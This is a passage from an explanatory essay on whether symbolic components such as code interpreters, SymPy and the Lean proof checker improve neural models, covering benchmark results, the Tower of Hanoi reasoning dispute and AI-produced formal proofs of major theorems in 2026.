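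Some of that huge gain has causes other than explicit rules. Schema used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The standard setup also put the model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled after a much simpler change, which let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense its history when it grew too long.

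Newer models also gain a lot from such memory. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. Part of Schema's advantage may therefore come from keeping a reliable record of the game, and a program is one good format among several for that record.

### Rules, hand-given knowledge and scale

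Structure itself most clearly improves generalisation to larger problems. Neural Logic Machines are given no task-specific rules, yet what they learn on short lists works on longer ones. An exact program also works on larger problems, regardless of who or what wrote it. With new combinations, structure helps the program's operations generalise but not the network's perception.

Most of the Concept Learner's saving in data, by contrast, seems to come from knowledge that people supplied. The best evidence for this is TbD, which had the explicit steps without the hand-written operations and needed at least as much data as MAC. Li and colleagues' results also support this. Adding more hand-written programs soon stopped helping, but generating more puzzles from them continued to help. A modest amount of human knowledge can therefore help a lot, and a network can absorb it through training data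 as well as through rules.

Scale has closed much of the gap in accuracy. General models now solve over 90 percent of ARC-AGI-2, and in the comparison by Stein and colleagues, a prompted general model beat a trained hybrid on CLEVR by 15 points. But scale has not made learning more data-efficient, since these models were pretrained on vastly more data than CLEVR's 70,000 images. This may not matter to someone who can use an existing model, but rules may still be the most practical source of information for someone with a few thousand measurements from a new scientific instrument and no model trained on similar data.

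Nobody has yet varied the symbolic layer while holding everything else constant. Li and colleagues came close, but their puzzles don't test new combinations separately from larger problems. *Schema* (2026) compares its system with ordinary coding agents that use the same model and can also run code and keep notes, but it doesn't vary the training data.

The missing experiment would train two copies of one pretrained vision-language model on the same pictures and questions. One copy would learn to write programs for an exact executor. The other would learn to answer directly, with extra training examples generated by running the same operations, so that both copies had the same human knowledge. Researchers would vary the number of examples, withhold certain combinations of colors and shapes, and test on scenes larger than any in training. They would repeat everything with models of several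 sizes. If the program-writing copy's lead shrank steadily as the models grew, scale could eventually replace the symbolic layer. If the lead persisted on the larger scenes, the exact executor would be contributing something that neither scale nor the extra examples had supplied.

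## Does running a program beat reasoning in text or images?

In the PAL experiment on school problems with large numbers, the same model did far better when it wrote Python than when it reasoned in words. But that comparison changed both how the model expressed its reasoning, in code instead of prose, and what did the calculation, an interpreter instead of the model. Code might help even if nobody runs it, because it makes a model name each quantity and put the steps in a definite order. Or the whole gain might come from the interpreter, which makes no arithmetic mistakes.

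If writing code were enough, an end-to-end network could get the benefit by learning to reason in code without an executor, and the case for symbolic layers would be weaker.

### The same program with and without Python

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two changes by adding a middle condition. They gave each problem to a language model in three ways:

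1. The model reasoned in prose and was not allowed to use code.
2. The model wrote a Python program and then simulated it, working through the steps in text to predict the output.
3. A Python interpreter ran the program from the second condition.

To add up 40 prices in the second condition, for example, the model would write a loop and then keep the running total itself. Comparing prose with simulated code shows the effect of the notation, since the model does all the computation in both. Comparing simulated with executed code shows the effect of the executor, since the program is the same.

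The test had 1,113 problems across 40 tasks with checkable answers. Six models attempted every problem three times: Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B. Overall, they scored 17.21 percent with prose, 17.37 percent with simulated code and 48.84 percent with executed code. The table shows the scores for the main groups of tasks.

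| Tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Hard optimization, such as finding the shortest round trip | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Tasks whose steps grow with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Selection and string matching | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Scheduling, fast sorting and geometry | 68 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

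Writing code made almost no difference unless Python ran it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between prose and simulated code runs from −0.30 to 0.61 points, so the true difference could be zero. Running the code added 23 to 37 points for each of the six models. The zeros in the last row are odd, because even small models can write a sorting program. The answer format may be the cause, but whatever the cause, it affected all three conditions.

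A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Let *c* be the share of problems for which the executed program gives the right answer. Let *e* be the share of those that the model gets wrong when it simulates the program, and *r* the share of the other problems that it gets right anyway. Then:

gain from execution = c × e − (1 − c) × r

The first term was 33.08 percent of all cases, in which Python got the right answer and the model's simulation didn't. The second was 1.61 percent, in which the simulation was right and Python's result was wrong or missing. The difference is the gain of 31.47 points. Since *c* was 48.84 percent, *e* was about 68 percent, which means that when a model had written a program that worked, its simulation got the output wrong about two times in three.

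Tong and colleagues also checked whether prose contains useful reasoning that code leaves out. They had models translate their programs into prose, then gave the model this prose with the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0 percent with the question alone, 52.0 percent with the translated program and 56.5 percent with its original prose reasoning. Across the three models in this test, scores with the two kinds of prose didn't differ significantly, although Haiku scored slightly lower with the translation in every version of the test.

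All six models were well below the late-2026 frontier. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent with prose, 41.4 percent with simulated code and 54.0 percent with executed code. The last figure leaves out 26 problems, but counting them all as failures only lowers it to 50.0 percent, which is still the highest of the three. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 percent, but these figures cover 330, 158 and 138 problems respectively, so they aren't comparable. The notation may matter more for stronger models, but these results aren't enough to tell. They do suggest that the gain from execution shrinks as models get better at calculating in text.

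### An interpreter against training to reason

Developers can also improve a model's reasoning by using reinforcement learning to train it to write long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared such reasoning models with ordinary models that had a Python interpreter. One of the four pairs it compared was DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built from V3.

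The ordinary models could alternate between prose and code for up to ten rounds. The full method, CodeAdapt, also gave them two worked examples for each task. A model produced these examples itself by making six attempts at each of five practice problems. The researchers then kept the solutions that best helped it solve the other practice problems.

The table shows average scores across the four pairs. All are percentages except the score on unrelated words, which measures how different the words are in meaning.

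| Task | Ordinary model, prose | With interpreter | With interpreter and examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow precise instructions | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Write text under constraints | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Answer questions about a story | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Choose unrelated words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correct typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
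| Reach a target using ten numbers | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

With both the interpreter and the examples, ordinary models beat the reasoning models on six tasks and tied with them on logic puzzles. They also scored higher overall in three of the four pairs. DeepSeek V3 had the largest lead, scoring 67.2 percent compared with 54.7 percent for R1.

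Some of these gains have an obvious connection to code. One problem is to write a paragraph of four sentences that end in specified words. A model can write a draft, have Python check the last word of each sentence, and correct any that are wrong.

But the reasoning models got neither the examples nor the interpreter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of execution. In a further test, DeepSeek V3's simple average across the eight tasks was 44.7 in prose, 50.1 in prose with examples, and 70.1 with examples and the interpreter. The interpreter seems to account for most of the gain, though it also gave the model extra rounds to find and fix mistakes.

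Code can't account for all of the method's gains. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did about 80 percent of its reasoning on logic puzzles in code when using the method, but rarely used code for questions about stories. Its score on the story questions still rose from 54.2 to 60.6 percent, and the examples alone had raised it to 58.1.

The clear exception was competition mathematics, where reasoning models led by 23 points. These problems often depend on an idea that the solver needs before writing any program. A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a reasoning model to use an interpreter.

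### Exact algebra for competition problems

A more specialized executor can help with such problems. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models write complete solutions using SymPy, an algebra library that keeps numbers such as √2 exact instead of rounding them to 1.414.

In one problem, a triangle has sides AB = 4, BC = 6 and AC = 8, with squares drawn outwards on AB and BC. The task is to find the distance between the squares' outer corners nearest B. The cosine of the angle at B is (16 + 36 − 64) / 48, or −1/4. The squared distance is then 16 + 36 + 48 × (−1/4), which is 40, so the answer is 2√10. SymCode found this, while two methods that reasoned in prose gave wrong answers.

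SymCode also asks the model to include checks in the program, for example that a length is positive. An extended version, SymCode+, returns any error message to the model for another attempt. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues compared both versions with three ways of reasoning in prose: going step by step, exploring several lines of reasoning and dropping the weak ones, and splitting the problem into parts. These are the percentages for GPT-5-nano, the strongest of the three models in the test:

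| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 93.4 | 63.2 | 51.6 |
| Several lines of reasoning | 88.2 | 68.0 | 51.7 |
| Splitting into parts | 91.2 | 64.0 | 48.3 |
| SymCode | 90.8 | 76.8 | 61.7 |
| SymCode+ | 91.4 | 80.0 | 65.0 |

SymCode's headline gain of up to 13.6 points is over step-by-step prose on OlympiadBench. Its gain over the best prose method there is 8.8 points. On MATH-500, the easiest set, prose did better. Llama 3.2, which is weaker at writing code, scored 31.2 percent on OlympiadBench with SymCode and 36.8 percent with the best prose method. SymCode caught up with prose only when the model was given the error messages.

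None of the baselines ran code, so the table can't show whether SymCode is better than a simpler system such as PAL. A test on AIME provides partial evidence. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 61.7 percent when the error messages were removed, to 58.5 when the checks were removed too, and to 48.3 when the programs also had to use ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy. That last score is no better than reasoning in prose, so an executor helps only if it can do the kind of calculation the problem needs.

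### Problems whose answer is a video

A program can also compete with reasoning in images. Some researchers hope that video models will solve visual problems by generating the solution frame by frame. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a benchmark built for such models, with five problems for each of 100 kinds of task. Each problem gives a first frame and a written request, and the answer is a video. An automatic checker scores the video from 0 to 1 against the known solution.

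The agents wrote programs that drew the video. They had one attempt and 30 minutes per problem, could not see the solution, and were not allowed to use any model that generates images or video. In one problem, they were shown three circles, 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, and had to choose which of four candidates came next. Claude Code's program measured the circles, found that each was 18 pixels wider than the last, and chose the one that was 75 pixels wide. Codex chose the same circle, but it did so before writing its program, which only drew the answer.

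| Category | Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | Claude Code (Fable 5.1) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Best video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.488 |
| Abstraction | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.741 |
| Spatiality | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| Knowledge | 0.872 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.699 |
| Transformation | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
| Overall | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.670 |

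The best video model had even trained on the same kinds of tasks, with the checker's score as its reward. The next best scored 0.562, and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 0.309.

Luo and colleagues warn that the perception scores exaggerate the agents' advantage. Those tasks mostly require finding and measuring objects, which code can do exactly when the shapes have flat colors and sharp edges. A program that selects pixels by color would often fail on photographs, where objects have texture and shadows and partly hide one another. Perception is also the largest category, so it strongly affects the overall score. The agents' lead is much smaller on transformation tasks, which involve changing objects over time.

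The comparison is also less controlled than the one by Tong and colleagues. The agents and video models are different networks with different training, and the agents could test and revise their work, while each video model produced a single sample. The results show that coding agents are currently the better tool for these problems, but not how much of their lead comes from running programs.

Weaker models often didn't benefit from being able to write code. Luo and colleagues also tested 23 open-weight models. Four of them, including Llama 3.3 70B, never called a tool in 500 attempts and so scored zero. Qwen3-32B usually wrote the outline of a program and stopped without running it, and it delivered only 25 videos. Qwen3-Coder-Next delivered 498 videos but scored only 0.264. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored 0.572, higher than all but the best video model.

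### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A public argument in 2025 also centered on the difference between writing a procedure and carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that can be made larger without changing the rules. The models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list.

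Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and fell to near zero for larger towers. Around the same point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their token limit. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that reasoning models are limited in exact computation and don't develop reasoning that generalizes to harder problems.

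In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that long solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some puzzles in Apple's study were impossible. These puzzles required six or more actors and their agents to cross a river in a boat for three, under rules about who could be left together. He then asked several models to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the answers were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

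According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said the reply was a joke filled with errors, and Marcus dismissed it for those reasons in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But some of the reply's points were sound. Shojaee and colleagues' revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs.

Output limits don't explain the remaining failures. The solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. In a seven-disk example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 at move 23. It kept making invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that every disk had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

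A more plausible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves. That is 77 percent for 8 disks, 36 percent for 10 and 2 percent for 12. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a different task, finding the largest possible sum from a list without using two neighboring numbers. Even with the full algorithm in the prompt, the models' accuracy declined as the list got longer, following the curve that the error model predicts.

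Accumulated errors can't explain all the failures in Apple's study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few such crossings in training. The six people and the boat can be arranged in at most 128 ways, so a short search program could check them all.

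Newer models have shown similar drops. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They interpret such abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect accuracy to decline gradually under real algorithmic reasoning. But in the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy on the whole puzzle would also fall steeply if accuracy per move stayed constant. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested and may solve considerably larger puzzles.

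The two sides also disagreed about what to test. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning, and they compare this to a mathematics exam without software. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is also so well known that a model may have memorized the program. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Apple's results are evidence about end-to-end networks, while Lawsen's small test is evidence about models that write code. Both fit Tong and colleagues' finding that models can often write a correct procedure that they can't reliably carry out.

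### When running the program should win

Running code should do better when the program and its input contain everything the answer depends on, and a known procedure can compute the answer in the time available. These conditions make *c* large in the formula for the gain from execution. A long calculation makes *e* large as well, because the model has more chances to make mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi meets both conditions.

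Running a program usually doesn't help with correcting typos. Whether "form" should be "from" depends on what the writer meant, and a program has no simple rule for working that out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding an interpreter without examples lowered the average score on typos by about 5 points and on questions about stories by about 7. SymCode has trouble with arguments that are hard to express in SymPy, such as proofs by induction.

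Even when an answer is computable, the model can fail by writing a poor program. The task with ten numbers is to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program that tries every order, placement of parentheses and choice of operations would check more than 10¹⁵ expressions, far too many for the four-minute limit. The interpreter alone lowered the average score on this task from 39.7 to 31.3 percent, perhaps because the models didn't know how to write a good search. With two worked examples, the score rose to 89.5 percent.

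As models improve, *e* should fall, and models will need an executor less often for short calculations. Long calculations will remain harder to do without one. A model that made one uncorrected error in 100,000 moves would solve a 15-disk tower about 72 percent of the time, but a 20-disk tower only about three times in 100,000.

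## Mathematics: proofs in prose and proofs a computer checks

One wrong step in a long proof can ruin everything after it, as in a long list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A language model can write the same argument in prose, which people or other models have to judge, or in a formal language, in which a proof checker tests every step.

This makes mathematics a good place to compare the four designs, because all of them can attempt the same theorem. An end-to-end network can write the whole proof in prose, and a code-writing model can write a formal proof for a checker to run. A trained hybrid can learn from the checker's results, and a symbolic engine can search for a proof without a neural network.

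A symbolic layer can help find a proof, provide the feedback that trains a network, or check the finished result. A system may need it for only one of these jobs.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Here is a short theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *k* such that *n* + *n* = 2*k*, which means that *n* + *n* is always even. The second line proves this by giving *n* as the value of *k*, then calling `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, to show that *n* + *n* = 2*n*. Lean would have rejected the proof if the value given were *n* + 1.

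Procedures such as `omega` fill in the details, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every resulting step. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the person or network that wrote the proof. They still have to read the first line, because Lean can't check whether it states the theorem they had in mind.

Stating a theorem can be far easier than proving it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) uses an early version of Lean to state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Instead of proving it, van Doorn added an axiom that makes Lean accept any statement as true. The same axiom would let someone "prove" that 1 = 2, so anyone reviewing a Lean proof also needs to check which axioms it uses.

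### AlphaGeometry: a network that adds points

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry in January 2024. Its symbolic engine applies a fixed set of geometric rules to the facts about a diagram until it can derive nothing new. Many proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. When the engine can't complete a proof, a language model proposes such a point, and the engine tries again.

Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The network might propose adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then finish the proof:

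1. BD equals CD, because D is the midpoint.
2. Triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, and AB equals AC.
3. All three sides match, so the two triangles are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

The engine also produced the network's training data. It started from random diagrams, derived whatever it could, and traced each conclusion back to the steps behind it. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion or its assumptions, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million training examples without any human-written proofs.

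DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students. The symbolic engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the network's help. The average gold medalist would have solved about 26. The symbolic layer did all three jobs in AlphaGeometry, but this design depends on a special feature of geometry, where a short list of rules covers most deductions and the missing idea is often just a point.

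### AlphaProof: a reward for proofs that pass

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, works in Lean and so isn't limited to geometry. Given the goals that remain to be proved, the network proposes a next step, and Lean either rejects it or carries it out and returns the new goals. For example, to prove a formula for every natural number, the network might propose induction. Lean would replace the original goal with two: prove the formula for 0, and prove it for *n* + 1 assuming it holds for *n*. A search procedure explores many sequences of steps until one leaves no goals.

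The checker's result is the training reward. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it, which helps it solve harder problems later.

Because Lean rejects wrong proofs, this reward avoids a flaw in the training of the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, whose parser could earn a reward for a wrong program that happened to return the right answer.

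To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them, because a statement that differs from the original problem is still a mathematical statement.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

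Chiatti and colleagues point out that people can verify AlphaProof's output but can't learn from the system why it proposed a particular intermediate result. People can inspect the finished proof in Lean, but the steps are still chosen inside a neural network.

### Gold medals in prose

In 2025 general language models beat this result without writing any Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model read the official problems and write its proofs in prose within the contest's time limits. OpenAI ran its model on the published problems itself, without officially taking part in the IMO. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the threshold for gold.

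Systems that wrote formal proofs also did well that year:

| System | Form of proof | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | 5 | Contest time, no tools; three former medalists graded it |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 5 | Contest time; the IMO's own coordinators graded it |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean | 5 | Problems given in Lean |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean | 4, and part of another | Three days; it completed a fifth proof later |

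The two approaches reached about the same level, but the prose models needed less time and no translation. DeepMind built specialized systems around symbolic engines in 2024 and got a better score from a general model a year later, a result broadly consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

The formal systems had also begun to rely on prose. Aristotle, for instance, drafts an informal argument, breaks it into intermediate results, and then tries to prove those in Lean. A model can sketch a plan in prose without settling every detail, then use Lean to check which parts work.

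### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems moved from contest problems to some of the most famous theorems in mathematics. Several of the resulting proofs have Lean versions, but Lean was used at different stages of the work.

| Theorem | Source of the argument | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Published proofs by people | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Published proofs by people | 43.1 million lines in 24 days |
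| Navier–Stokes blowup | AI agents, in about 88 hours | 17 further hours |
| Unique Games Conjecture | AI; unclear whether prose or Lean came first | Yes |
| Generalized Riemann Hypothesis | AI; unclear whether prose or Lean came first | 17.4 million lines |

**Fermat's Last Theorem** states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked version, which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

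Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed that it passes. Compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library. In *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, he writes that the Lean proof closely follows the early literature and "adds nothing" mathematically. He was already 99.9 percent sure the theorem's proof was right, and for him the news was that AI could now formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in days.

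Anthropic repeated the task with a newer model and 1,000 agents (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents took 28.7 hours and wrote a proof of somewhat under 2 million lines, one-seventh as long as the first. But they had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results that the first project had already proved.

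**The classification of finite simple groups.** Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. All finite groups are built from simple groups, and the classification lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. People at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents in translating it into Lean.

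The translation exposed mistakes in the published arguments, though the classification itself turned out to be correct. Most were minor, such as typographical errors or missing assumptions, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) counts 34 noteworthy points where the Lean proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a result the classification depends on. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to work around that problem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

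The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. In September 2026, a system of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof in prose and in Lean.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it. The complete argument therefore existed before the complete Lean version, although individual agents may have used Lean for smaller steps.

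**The Unique Games Conjecture** implies that for many optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly, it is too hard even to get slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, along with hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof has a Lean version, but only some of the others do.

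In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns functions closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, longer than Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Is a checker needed to find a proof?

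Results since 2025 show that a model can find difficult proofs without a formal symbolic layer. They include Navier–Stokes, which had been open for decades, as well as Olympiad problems, which are short and might have been a special case. AlphaGeometry needed its symbolic engine, but the 2025 models that wrote proofs in prose solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem without one.

The two proofs with an unclear history don't settle the matter, and the projects on Fermat's Last Theorem and finite simple groups can't, because people had already found the main arguments. The agents did have to fill in a huge number of missing details, and they used Lean constantly to do so. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent wrote Lean, built it, and fixed what failed before submitting it to the shared project, the same way a coding agent repairs a program.

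Formal statements can also help large teams divide the work. In Anthropic's first project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done. A shared graph solved this by linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Each piece had its own file, which Lean could check separately, so an agent could build on another's result without rereading the proof. With a prose argument, the agent would also inherit any hidden mistake in that result. The second run replaced the special platform with an ordinary database and shared code, but still used Lean to check each piece.

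### Is it needed for training?

AlphaProof could not have learned as it did without Lean, which was its only source of feedback on whether its proofs were correct. It is less clear whether a model that writes proofs in prose needs the same kind of feedback.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in prose. DeepSeek first trained a language model to grade such proofs and point out their flaws, and added a check on whether those flaws were real. It then used the grades as the reward for training a model to write proofs. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

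A neural grader gives a weaker guarantee than Lean. If it misses a certain kind of gap, training can teach the prover to leave such gaps, because they don't lower its score. DeepSeek also needed human experts to grade proofs at the start. But a neural grader can judge any argument a person can write down, including one in a field whose basic definitions nobody has yet put into Lean.

It is less clear how the strongest models were trained. Marra and colleagues say that developers already use feedback from proof checkers to train language models, but don't measure how much this contributes. Neither OpenAI nor Google published enough about its 2025 model to rule out that Lean was used in its training. A model that writes its proofs in prose at the contest may still have gained some of its skill from training with a checker.

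### Is it needed to check the result?

The case for checking proofs by computer is strongest in mathematics, although people have long accepted proofs without it. Graders could read the 2025 Olympiad solutions in the usual way, and mathematicians had trusted the classification of finite simple groups for years before Axiom formalized it. The formal check found flaws in the published proof but didn't overturn the theorem.

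However, people check proofs slowly. Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and reviewers found a serious gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than experts can review them. When OpenAI released its results in October, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human.

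The prose can also be very hard to follow. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, compared the paper to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She couldn't read it without AI help, and had to ask GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of what one central construction achieves, which it put together from claims in different parts of the paper. For a paper like this, the Lean version gives mathematicians a reason to believe the theorem before they understand why it's true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) similarly credits the Lean check with giving mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

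So of the three jobs, checking is where a symbolic layer is hardest to replace, at least when a proof is too long or obscure for people to review. Another language model could review the prose, but it might miss the same mistake as the model that wrote it. A formal version adds less when the proof is short and clearly written.

A Lean proof doesn't replace a readable one. Moshkovitz still hopes for a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Buzzard plans to continue his own project, partly to give people a document in which they can explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also expects formalization to change how mathematicians review one another's work. Some papers in his field rely on results that are "known to the experts" but may never have been fully written down. Translating those papers into Lean would show exactly what they assume.

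## What a symbolic layer guarantees and what it leaves unchecked

Even Lean, which checks every step of a proof, doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Other symbolic layers have the same limit, and most also depend on a network's interpretation of an image or request. These limits matter because supporters often recommend hybrids for their reliability. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said that combining networks with symbols could suit medical or military decisions because people can see how the symbolic part works.

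A shop might use software that reads a customer's message and a photographed receipt, then pays a refund. The refund may not exceed the price on the receipt, and a program can enforce this rule exactly. If the price is $18, the program will never pay $19.

But the guarantee covers only the comparison of two numbers. If the network reads the 18 as 78, the program will allow a refund of $78. If the shop doesn't refund sale items but nobody wrote a rule about them, the program will refund them too. If a customer sends the same receipt twice, the program will pay twice, because each payment obeys the rule. As Marra and colleagues put it, a guarantee holds relative to a formal specification. People get what they wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols mean what the specification assumes.

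### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

A training penalty only encourages a network to follow a rule. Even a system that breaks the rule an average of once in 1,000 decisions has about a 63 percent chance of breaking it at least once in the next 1,000.

Constrained decoding enforces a rule on a language model's output. The model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A grammar, a formal definition of valid text, determines which tokens may come next. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the refund software must fill in a form whose next entry is a number, and the model gives "about" a probability of 0.6, "18" a probability of 0.3 and "78" a probability of 0.1. The grammar rules out "about", so the probabilities of "18" and "78" become 0.75 and 0.25. The entry will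 now be a number, but the grammar doesn't ensure that it is the right one.

A constraint layer does the same for combinations of outputs. Suppose a self-driving car's network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.6 and "go" a probability of 0.7, and treats the two as independent. A rule forbids going when there is a pedestrian. The layer removes that combination and divides the other three by their total, 0.58:

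| Reading and action | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, go | 0.42 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, stop | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| No pedestrian, go | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No pedestrian, stop | 0.12 | 0.21 |

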